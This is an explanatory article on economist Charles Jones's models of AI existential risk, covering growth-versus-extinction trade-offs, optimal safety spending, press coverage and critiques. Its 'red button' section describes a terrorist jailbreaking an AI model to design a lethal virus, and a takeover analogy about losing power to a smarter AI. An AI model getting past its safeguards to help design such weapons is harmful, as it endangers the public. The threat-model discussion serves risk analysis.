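# Charles I. Jones's interviews and press coverage on AI existential risk

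## Who Jones is and what he means by AI risk

Charles I. Jones, who goes by Chad, is an economist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business (GSB) who studies long-run economic growth. Since 2023 he has also applied the tools of that field to existential risk from AI, by which he means the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. He has written two papers on the subject and explained them to economists, policymakers, business school alumni and podcast listeners. He asks what a society should do about the risk across a range of guesses about its size, and does not claim to know how large it is.

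Jones earned his doctorate at MIT in 1993, taught at Stanford and then at Berkeley, and returned to Stanford in 2008. According to his Stanford GSB faculty page, *Charles I. Jones*, he has written textbooks on growth and on macroeconomics and is a former co-editor of *Econometrica*, one of the main journals in economics.

### Ideas, people and machines

Jones's route to AI starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of physical things. A firm that wants to make a million workers more productive with computers needs a million computers, but one vaccine design can serve any number of people. Jones credits this insight to Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for it. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a September 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) argued that living standards depend on the total number of ideas people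 have ever had, which in turn depends on how many people are looking for them. He concluded that, in the long run, growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of people.

AI could break the last step, because software might do the looking. A human researcher needs years of education, but with a program "you can just spin up a million instances of it," Jones says in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024). He saw a small example of this in late 2024, when he gave o1 Pro, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, a problem on optimal population that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. It returned five pages of equations and the right answer in five minutes. He told the San Francisco audience that he had been lucky the first time and that the model makes mistakes, but that it also catches mistakes he makes.

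An AI capable enough to speed up invention may also be capable enough to do enormous harm, and Jones suspects that a world with very fast growth would also be one with real existential risk. "Maybe those two things go together," he said to Gilson. He offers this as a hunch, without proof, but it explains why a growth economist would treat the two as one problem.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), his first paper on that problem, Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He weighs the extra growth that AI might bring against the probability that AI causes human extinction. In his second, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he asks what share of national income would be worth spending each year to lower that probability. The answer depends on how much people value their own lives, how big the danger is and how well the spending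 works. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, highlighted his admission that this question had first struck him as too open-ended for standard economics.

### From a lecture for economists to a podcast

Jones first explained AI risk publicly on May 26, 2023, in an academic lecture to an academic audience for Markus' Academy, a series hosted by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier. He imagined a planner who decides how intensively to use AI, where more use increases both growth and the probability of extinction, and he solved for the point at which to stop. The written summary covers two such models in some detail but doesn't explain how AI would kill people.

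A year later, Stanford GSB published Gilson's article, which explained the same models to general readers without the equations. In it, Jones cautioned that none of his results were predictive or prescriptive, and he stressed how much they depended on whose risk tolerance the model used. He noted that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person.

In 2025 he spoke increasingly to policymakers and their advisers, and he began to recommend action. His slides for a January talk at the International Monetary Fund (Jones 2025) included the question of what to do about catastrophic risks alongside more familiar questions about growth and how income divides between labor and capital. In September, at the San Francisco Fed, he said the world was probably underinvesting in AI safety by a factor of 100. He attributed the change partly to o1 Pro, which had convinced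 him that AI was moving much faster than he had thought.

Jones's last such appearance before he changed employer was on If/Then, Stanford GSB's podcast. McDowell (2026) wrote up the episode, with a transcript, on June 10, 2026. Most of the conversation was about growth, jobs and where people will find meaning if machines do their work, and Jones sounded relaxed about much of that. But he described himself as "more nervous than the average economist" about catastrophe, and probably more worried than he had been a year earlier. One reason was his research on weak links, the tasks that production cannot do without, which had led him to think that AI's harms could arrive well before most of its benefits. The other was Mythos, an Anthropic model that seemed to him to match the best human hackers already.

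After 2023, AI risk made up a smaller share of Jones's public comments, but his claims about it grew stronger. Over that time, his view of how fast AI was improving changed more than his economic models did.

### The concepts behind his numbers

Jones's figures rest on some standard economic tools that he explains only briefly when he speaks.

Log utility is a formula for how income turns into wellbeing, in which each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. A raise from $50,000 to $100,000 a year adds as much as a raise from $100,000 to $200,000, or from $200,000 to $400,000. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but it still adds something, even after a person has become fifty times richer.

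Risk aversion is a number that measures how fast extra income loses its value. Log utility has a value of one, and Jones also tries two and three. At two, going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds half as much satisfaction as going from $50,000 to $100,000, and the next doubling adds half as much again. All possible further doublings, including the first, are together worth only twice the first one. At three, they are worth only a third more than the first. Someone with preferences like these has little reason to risk a comfortable life for a chance at becoming fantastically rich, hence the name. As Jones told the San Francisco audience, "I don't need another iPhone. Just don't kill me." Under log utility, his simplest model accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very fast growth, but the acceptable chance falls sharply when he raises the number.

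US agencies weigh safety spending against deaths avoided using the value of a statistical life, about $10 million per life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of dying from a badly designed road, and each would pay $100 to have it fixed. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The figure does not price any particular person's life. Jones's spending paper builds on the reverse calculation, which starts from the value per life and works out how much avoiding a given risk is worth. Gilson (2026), in a second Stanford article on his work, quotes his example of a 1 percent chance of death. At $10 million a life, avoiding it is worth $100,000, which is more than US income per person for a year.

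### The red button and the spaceship

Jones tells two stories about how AI could kill people on a vast scale, in nearly the same form each time.

In the bad-actor scenario, a person uses AI to do harm, rather than the AI acting on its own. A future version of ChatGPT or Claude can answer any question that the smartest human could answer, and perhaps harder ones. A terrorist gets past its safeguards and asks for a virus that is extremely lethal, highly contagious and slow to show symptoms, so that it spreads before anyone notices. In the version Jones told in San Francisco, the terrorist also asks for the cure and keeps it private. Jones compares this with nuclear weapons. He argues that the world has survived the nuclear age so far, though only barely, partly because very few parties had access to the red button. A powerful AI sold for $20 a month would put a red button in front of eight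 billion people, and even if only one in a billion were willing to press it, that would be eight people.

The scenario requires that the model can design such a virus, that its safeguards fail, and that someone manages to make and release it. Jones says people can easily "jailbreak" every current model, meaning talk it out of its restrictions. He is less sure about the lab work. In the podcast he grants that the terrorist might need a laboratory and that most attempts would probably fail, but replies that the AI could design a hundred viruses instead of one. This answers the objection that many designs would fail better than the objection that the terrorist couldn't do the lab work.

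The alien-intelligence scenario has no human villain. Jones imagines us learning this afternoon that a spacecraft is passing Pluto on its way toward Earth. People would be thrilled at first, he says, and then uneasy, because whoever built it must be far more advanced than we are. On Earth, such meetings have often gone badly for the weaker side. His example is the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, after which, by his figure, 90 percent of the Indigenous population died. He considers AI alien because its makers try to shape its goals but do not really know what they are. He ends with a question he heard from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, when they were on a panel together: "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us forever?" Jones doubts that there is a good answer.

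He rightly calls this second scenario more speculative. The analogy is useful for showing why intelligence greater than ours is a reason for concern, but it provides no probability. When Jones told the San Francisco audience that there might be a 10 percent chance of the spaceship ending badly, he was reacting to an imagined event, so the figure shouldn't be read as an estimate of AI risk. The comparison also leaves out that humans are building AI and can test it or decline to build it, an advantage they would not have with visitors.

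Neither story quite matches the event in his models, where everyone dies. A virus deadlier than Ebola could kill billions and still leave survivors. By 2026 he was also talking about attacks on the electricity grid or the banks, which are nearer and more plausible dangers but resemble extinction even less. When he speaks, he switches freely between "catastrophic" and "existential".

Jones is not an AI researcher. He takes the danger seriously mainly because the people building the technology said it was real, and he reasons that if they worry, everyone else should too. He names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. By his account, they all thought early on that AI might matter more than electricity or the internet and might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Gilson's 2024 article opens with Altman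 telling a conference in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world," moments before announcing that he had just funded a new AI safety venture, OpenAI.

This is an appeal to authority, but a fairly good one, since these people know the technology and their warnings do not obviously help them sell it. A cynic might reply that calling a product world-changing is a kind of advertising. The warnings show that informed people think the risk is worth worrying about, but not whether the chance is 1 percent or 50.

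In the January 2026 article, Gilson writes that Jones is not an AI "doomer," someone who thinks catastrophe is all but inevitable. Jones finds some of the arguments for that view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* interesting, but his own argument doesn't depend on them. He argues that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would justify large-scale action because so many lives are at stake.

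### Where he speaks from now

On June 30, 2026, Jones went on leave from Stanford and became an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He works at the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house think tank. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh also chose him to co-lead a group on productivity and jobs, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, an announcement from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. The other leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Asha Sharma, who runs Microsoft's Xbox business.

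When Anthropic first contacted Jones about a job matters for weighing what he has said. His essay "AI and Our Economic Future" appeared in the Summer 2026 issue of the American Economic Association's *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Its abstract, which the journal's managing editor reprinted in Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, warns of bad actors who use AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. According to the author's note that the Chinese site Huxiu carries with its translation, Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, Anthropic contacted him only after the essay was finished and in proofs. Both risk papers are older than the essay. It is less clear whether the podcast also came before the contact, since it was released less than three weeks before he started the job and the note does not date the first contact.

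*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a July 2026 *Washington Post* report on AI companies' recruitment of prominent economists, including Jones, quotes two people on whether the new hires can speak freely. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI's effect on workers, expected them to push for the release of more data, but said the public would lose out if they could not speak freely. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, was more critical. He compared their position to working for Exxon and wanting to write about climate change. He also said that former academics had sent him papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish, without naming the companies. Anthropic told the *Post* that Jones serves on the Federal Reserve task force as an independent expert. Jack Clark, who heads the institute, had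 said in May that its research produces better data for the world even when the findings about AI are negative.

Nobody in the report alleges that Anthropic has restrained Jones, and its subject is research on jobs, not extinction. But his own position is awkward, because he has long cited Amodei's warnings as evidence and the company Amodei runs now pays him. He has also argued in public for heavy taxes on the chips that companies like Anthropic buy. His publications since the move do not show whether he would still do so. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that lists him as a co-author, compares what the company's staff and the American public expect AI to do to work. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) returns to weak links and growth.

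## How much risk of extinction would faster growth justify?

Jones bases this question on a scene in the film *Oppenheimer* and calls it the Oppenheimer question. Before the first atomic test, the physicists wonder whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they calculate that the chance is really small. In his San Francisco talk, Jones asked how small is small enough. Suppose AI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year, the US average for the past 150 years, to 10 percent, but there is some chance that using it kills everyone on Earth. Would you accept a 1 percent chance, or even a 10 percent chance?

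Jones has answered this question with two models. In the yearly model, the danger recurs every year that AI runs, and society chooses how long to run it. In the one-time model, the danger comes once, at the start, and society chooses whether to go ahead. In his public remarks, Jones doesn't always make clear which model a number comes from.

### Forty years at 1 percent a year

The May 2024 Stanford article describes the yearly model, in which growth is 10 percent a year but each year also brings a 1 percent chance that AI ends the world. Over 40 years, people become more than 50 times richer, and the risk adds up to about one in three. Gilson notes that US income per person only doubled over the past 40 years. With log utility, Jones found that it is best to stop after 40 years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best never to start.

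The drop from 40 years to none follows from a short calculation in the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). A value of $10 million per life comes to about $250,000 for each year that a 40-year-old has left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Running AI for one more year makes survivors 10 percent richer in every later year, but carries a 1 percent chance of losing all those years. Because each year is worth six times what people consume in it, that risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. The gain is bigger, so AI should run. At a 2 percent risk, the loss is 12 percent, which exceeds the gain from even one year of AI.

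At a 1 percent risk the planner does stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The rule is to stop when

v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g / δ is 10. Under log utility, v(c) equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption relative to today's. The logarithm must therefore rise by 4, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, or 40 years of growth at 10 percent.

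In this model, one in three is the total risk that builds up by the best stopping point if the yearly risk is 1 percent, not the largest risk that society would accept. Jones has no evidence for that 1 percent, or for the 2 percent he compares it with, and writes in the paper that the values are "completely made up".

### Why the answer falls so steeply

The one-time model fits the Oppenheimer question better because it does give a maximum acceptable risk. In San Francisco, Jones put that maximum at 33 percent when risk aversion is 1 (log utility), 2 percent when it is 2, and 0.5 percent when it is 3. He had expected the three figures to be much closer together.

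The cause is the diminishing value of extra income, which Jones illustrates with a third iPhone that nobody needs. In the paper's formulas, if wellbeing today is 6 and death is 0, becoming 55 times richer raises wellbeing to 10 under log utility, and there is no upper limit. With a risk aversion of two, wellbeing can't rise above 7 however rich people become, and with three it can't rise above 6.5. A gain of half a point doesn't justify much risk of losing all 6, especially since ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver part of that gain anyway.

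In the working paper, Jones supposes that AI makes income infinite overnight. The acceptable risk of extinction still rises only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent at a risk aversion of two, and from 1.9 to 2.6 percent at three. With log utility, by contrast, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones calls unappealing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. At realistic levels of risk aversion, their planner may prefer not to develop such an AI at all if some risk of extinction would remain, and this can change only if wellbeing has no upper limit.

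Jones rejects the one-in-three answer for himself. "I'm not log utility at all," he told the San Francisco audience, because there was no way he would take that chance. His reaction is sensible, but if people choose their risk aversion by checking whether the answer sounds right, they can't then use the model to decide how much risk to accept. They can still use it to see what else their choice implies, and Jones found that his own choice had an implication he hadn't expected.

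### When AI also saves lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent would probably also produce medical breakthroughs, so Jones supposes that it cures enough cancer and heart disease to halve death rates. In his model, this raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With that gain, a planner with a risk aversion of three accepts a one-in-four chance of extinction.

The acceptable risk is higher when the benefit is longer life rather than money. Diminishing returns make a third iPhone nearly worthless, but they do not apply in the same way to extra years of life. "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying," Jones said. He had thought of himself as "a half a percent person", but by his own preferences he should now perhaps accept a 25 percent risk.

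In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarizes and extends the paper, Tom Houlden (2024) relays an example from Jones that explains the 25 percent. People value distant years somewhat less. If they discount the future at 1 percent a year, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth about 50 years today, and one of 200 years is worth about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50.

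Jones has given different starting points for this reversal. In the Stanford article, halving death rates raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to "25% or even more", while in the talk the acceptable risk starts at half a percent. In the working paper, 4 percent corresponds to a risk aversion of two, and half a percent to a risk aversion of three.

| Risk aversion | Yearly model, 1% a year (working paper) | One-time model (working paper) | One-time model, death rates halved (working paper) | San Francisco talk |
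|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 57% | 33% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.5%, or 25% with death rates halved |

That does not explain the whole difference, since the working paper gives 1.9 percent at a risk aversion of three. The rest probably comes from a revision. Houlden describes a later version of the one-time model, in which people can discount their own future at one rate while society discounts future generations at another. Setting both rates at 1 percent gives about 2 percent at a risk aversion of two and 0.5 percent at three, as in the talk. With log utility, the same rates give more than 50 percent, so the talk's one in three probably comes from the yearly model.

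The reversal depends on the gamble being the only way to get the cures. Later in the San Francisco talk, Jones suggested putting more effort into narrow medical AI, such as DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, which he thought was probably safer. If narrow systems could produce many of the same cures, fewer of the lives saved would count in favor of riskier AI, and the acceptable risk would fall back toward the lower figures.

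### How far the answer depends on the premises

Jones only suspects that fast growth and serious danger go together. His later work on weak links led him to fear that the danger could come without the growth, in which case society would be accepting the risk for a much smaller benefit.

The 10 percent growth rate is doubtful too. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep advancing very fast but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. Even 4.7 percent growth would double income in 15 years, which they call massive. For double-digit growth, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, among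 other things. They point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

Jones chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In the yearly model, a lower figure overturns the result. At 5 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, another year of AI brings a gain of 5 percent and a loss of 6 percent, so even a planner with log utility never starts. The one-time model is less sensitive. With 5 percent growth, the acceptable risk falls by half at a risk aversion of one, from 35 to about 17 percent, but only from 4.9 to about 3.2 percent at a risk aversion of two. When death rates are halved, lower growth hardly changes the acceptable risk, because almost all of the benefit comes from the medical progress.

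In both models, everyone also has the same income and the same attitude to risk. In the yearly model with a risk aversion of two, someone who consumes half the US average would run AI even at a 2 percent yearly risk, while someone who consumes twice the average would refuse it at 1 percent. Jones told Gilson that an extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poorer countries might be more willing to gamble. That assumes those countries would share in the growth.

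By the same logic, wealthy AI entrepreneurs should be among the most cautious. Jones suspects the opposite, because he thinks they may mind risk less. He raises that possibility directly under the 33 percent figure in his slides for an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). The disagreement matters because if the boldest developer goes ahead, everyone else faces the risk of extinction too.

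The models count future generations as well as people now alive, but at a discount. Counting them makes no difference in the yearly model, because a longer future raises the gains and the losses equally. In the one-time model, it can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite income, a risk aversion of two and unchanged death rates, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys more. If death rates are halved, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

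A 91 percent chance of extinction is hard to accept for anyone who values the future. Part of the problem is that the planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges in the paper that many people would distinguish between the two, and that doing so could lower the acceptable risk.

Houlden changes two other assumptions. In Jones's yearly model, the economy grows only while AI is running. When Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, a planner with nearly log utility runs AI for 15 years instead of 37, and a more risk-averse one never turns it on. Jones's assumption of no growth without AI is a serious weakness in the original figures, since the realistic alternative to fast growth is slower growth.

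He also considers a pause in AI development. In his example, AI brings 30 percent growth, and a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only for a planner with low risk aversion, and then only if the risk falls by the larger amount or the planner gives the future a lot of weight. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause and found that in many cases it was zero. In August 2025 he added a correction, saying that an error in his code had kept it from finding the best answer overall. The new code showed that some pauses were worthwhile, so his results are weak evidence against pausing.

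### How one in three became a claim about people

When writers shorten the yearly model's answer, they leave out the preferences it assumes. In Gilson's article, Jones attributes the one-in-three gamble to "people with log preferences in the simple model", but the sentence introducing that quotation says that "people would accept a substantial chance" of AI ending humanity within 40 years. The Digital Speaker, a website that summarized the article, moved further from the model, reporting that Jones's models suggest people might accept a one-in-three chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a 50-fold rise in income.

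Jones did not ask anyone whether they would accept that risk. The model's only evidence about real people's choices is the value of a statistical life, which is based on small risks. The rest comes from the formula for wellbeing and the invented yearly risk. Jones's caution that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive appears near the end of Gilson's article, well after the striking number.

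Jones himself has sometimes left out the one-in-three figure. It does not appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), the slides he showed at the International Monetary Fund in January 2025. There he writes that people with high living standards should "only take small risk", and then gives the 25 percent figure for halved death rates. Someone who saw only those slides would have a very different idea of what the paper found about trading extinction risk for income than someone who read only The Digital Speaker.

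## How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his second paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. In his San Francisco Fed talk, he said that his own preferences seemed to permit a 25 percent risk, then immediately said he hoped to get the risk "as low as possible."

### From Covid to 5 percent of GDP

Jones begins his public argument with the Covid pandemic, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. The US gave up about 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. Jones suspects that the chance of a catastrophe from AI is higher than 0.3 percent, yet spending to prevent one is far below 4 percent of GDP.

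The US may have overreacted to Covid, and Jones concedes in the paper that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. In San Francisco he responded to this doubt by citing an earlier study, in which he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that society would give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 percent of people. But they also started from a high value of life, so their study isn't independent support. The comparison also doesn't show how many deaths the 4 percent prevented, because 0.3 percent is the death rate that remained after the country had made that sacrifice.

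If a life is valued at $10 million, each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Since that sum protects the rest of a person's life, Jones spreads it over the period in which the danger might arrive. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP.

That is the price of removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. The short version leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones told the San Francisco audience that this was the tricky part and the reason for the paper.

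### How far money lowers the risk

In the paper's main case, the danger comes once, after ten years, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Two guesses describe what money can do about it. Jones supposes that half of the risk would remain however much anyone spent. He also supposes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the other half. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. In symbols,

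remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

where δ is the starting risk, φ is the share that money can remove, ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove, s is the share of GDP spent each year and T is the number of years.

With these values, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time. Halving the starting risk lowers the best level of spending to 8.3 percent of GDP, and doubling it raises that level to 23.2 percent. The lowest level in his 12 cases is 5.9 percent, when money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

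Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the wait from 5 to 20 years. He repeated the simulations with a future generation included, and again with starting risks of up to 10 percent.

| Simulations in Jones's paper | Average best spending, share of GDP per year | Runs where zero is best | Runs where at least 1% is best |
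|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today only, risk up to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation added | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| People alive today only, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The recommended spending is almost always either zero or a substantial amount. In the first set, fewer than 2 runs in 100 give an amount above zero but below 1 percent of GDP.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to justify its cost. Jones gives three changes to his main case that would each produce this result: a starting risk of 0.1 percent, a limit of one tenth on the share of the risk that spending can remove, or spending that is a fifth as effective. The best budget can therefore be zero either because the danger is negligible or because spending can do too little about it. In May 2024, Jones told Stanford GSB that "any investments in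 reducing that risk are really valuable," a stronger claim than his later model supports.

The ten million runs show how optimal spending varies within ranges that Jones chose himself, and having so many of them adds no evidence about the danger. So although optimal spending is zero in a third of the runs, that does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that safety spending is pointless.

### A cost that seems to be missing

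The percentages also look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each. Yet the recommended budget totals more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

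The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model calculates the reduction in risk from ten years of spending, but weighs that benefit against only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption makes the optimal spending zero in the main case, and probably in most runs of the first set of simulations too.

With the full cost included and everything else as in the main case, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP a year, which happens to be close to Jones's published average. Jones can still justify very large budgets, but only with a starting risk higher than 1 percent or safety work that achieves more per dollar than he assumed.

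Many AI researchers do put the risk higher. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 of them, in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a newer round that covered 1,580 researchers in 2024. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance, but the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A value per life saved doesn't measure how much it is worth to avoid a future in which people survive but have lost control.

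Danial Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed who discussed the paper at a July 2025 conference, doubted that such surveys should be relied on heavily. His slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, list framing and overconfidence among the possible biases. They also quote Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main AI research association, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer." Lashkari's deeper objection is that Jones treats the probability as a known number. People who don't know the odds may prefer to plan for the worst plausible case. That could justify spending more than Jones recommends, or less if the worst case is one in which spending doesn't reduce the risk.

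Jones responds to the uncertainty by saying that a 1 percent risk is already conservative and is enough to act on. That is a fair reason to take the problem seriously, but it is weak support for spending a particular share of GDP. The recommended share rises from zero at a 1 percent risk to 8 percent at a 5 percent risk, and no one can say which risk estimate is right.

### Leaving out future generations

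Jones stresses that his case is "selfish," meaning that the $10 million covers only people alive today. Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasize the potentially trillions of future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Jones wants to persuade readers who find that reasoning strange, and he notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley had already argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not need to count future people.

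When Jones adds one future generation, equal in size to today's population, the best budget in the main case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In his version, future people only strengthen an already strong case for spending. They matter more once the missing cost is included. At a 1 percent risk, the best budget in the main case is then zero if only living people count, and between 2 and 3 percent of GDP if the next generation counts too. The interests of living people alone still justify spending if the risk is higher or safety spending is more effective.

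Jones's "selfish" argument is that selfish people would accept the spending if everyone had to contribute, which in practice means taxes. If contributing were voluntary, a selfish person would let everybody else pay, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference to the danger. Jones also counts only the lives of the people who pay. If the US funded the work alone, the rest of the world would be protected for free, and anyone who cares about those lives would have a further reason to spend.

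### One percent of GDP or $100 billion?

Jones has given different figures for how much to spend. In a January 2025 draft, he wrote that investing at least 1 percent of GDP "is optimal" in most of the scenarios he considered. By March he had softened "is optimal" to "can be justified." In San Francisco that September, he chose $100 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of GDP, as an amount that would be easy to defend. But in the January 2026 Stanford article, Gilson reports that spending should ideally be at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and more than 20 percent in some scenarios. Jones told him, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," but said it was far above current spending.

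The $100 billion figure is the easiest of these to check because it doesn't require the model. It comes to a little under $300 per American a year, or almost $3,000 over ten years. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worth paying to lower the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. In the paper's main case, the spending falls short of this because it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. But someone who thinks a trillion dollars of research and security could remove a thirtieth of the risk should agree with Jones.

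The *New York Times* brought the 1 percent figure to a wider audience on November 15, 2025, with "An Economist Asked, How Much Should We Spend to Avoid the A.I. Apocalypse?" (headline and date as listed by the Austrian finance site finanzen.at, 2025). DT Next reprinted the piece without a byline as *Future-proofing*, which says that spending at least 1 percent was justified in "almost every scenario Jones looked at." That fits his 12 chosen cases, which all came out above 5 percent, but not the main simulations, where about a third of the runs came out below 1 percent. Gilson correctly states that about a third came out at zero. The *Times* piece mentioned that spending would be a bad idea if the risk were low or mitigation hopeless, but didn't indicate how often that happened.

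James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favor of faster technological progress, had covered the research eight months earlier. *The economics of AI apocalypse* (Pethokoukis, 2025) is mostly about Growiec and Prettner's paper, but it draws directly on Jones for the Covid comparison and for the figures of 1, 8 and 16 percent. Pethokoukis rejects the idea of stopping AI development, but thinks a federally funded "moonshot" on safety might be warranted. His openness to such spending, as a critic of AI pessimism, suggests that Jones's question can appeal to people who don't share Jones's worry.

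The economist Justin Wolfers asked nearly the same question in September 2026, in a piece called "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?" Like Jones, he weighs the risk with utility functions, but these are standard tools, so the resemblance doesn't show that he took the argument from Jones. Wolfers doesn't mention Jones in his follow-up five days later, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), where he argues that trillions of dollars in lost AI investment would be small next to stakes he puts in the quadrillions or quintillions.

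Estimates of current spending differ even more than the targets. Jones's claim of a 100-fold shortfall relies on his guess that the world spends "maybe a billion dollars" a year on AI safety, including companies' own spending. The *Times* piece used a figure from Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, who estimated from grant databases that worldwide spending was a little over $100 million in 2024. Grant databases would miss most of what AI companies spend on their own safety staff, which may explain much of the difference.

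One percent of US GDP is about 3,000 times McAleese's figure. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, the pseudonymous forum writer Impatient_Longtermist (2025) drew a similar claim from Jones's paper ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The multiple isn't very informative by itself, since it compares a disputed target for one country with a rough estimate of worldwide spending. Still, Jones's $100 billion would be large compared with actual spending unless that spending were far above either estimate.

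### Cheaper ways to save lives

Programs that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends can save a life in a poor country for roughly $5,000, about a two-thousandth of the value Jones uses for a life. An extra billion dollars could therefore save 200,000 lives through such programs. To save as many in expectation, counting everyone on Earth, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points.

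This is a serious objection for a donor choosing where to give, though the best charities could not absorb hundreds of billions at that price. It has less force against Jones, who asks how much consumption Americans should give up for their own safety. The US government fixes dangerous roads even though malaria nets are a cheaper way to save lives.

Judith Chevalier, another economist, challenged the $10 million value of a life. According to Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, she calculated that society's spending on asteroid risk implies a value closer to $750,000. Eliminating a 1 percent risk would then be worth $7,500 a person, or about 0.4 percent of GDP a year over 20 years. Jones's $100 billion would barely be worth spending if it removed the whole risk, and 1 percent of GDP would be too much. But asteroid budgets reflect what governments have chosen to spend, and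 that choice may be a mistake. Lashkari offers a more encouraging precedent in climate change, on which he estimates the US spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

### What the money would buy

Jones asked what anyone would do with $100 billion a year for safety and answered, "Clearly, I don't know." He suggested giving safety researchers more computing power, and recalled that OpenAI had promised its safety staff 20 percent of its computing power, a plan that "maybe" hadn't worked out. He also favored narrow medical AI, though this would lower the risk from general AI only if it replaced some general AI. He trusted smarter people to come up with other ideas.

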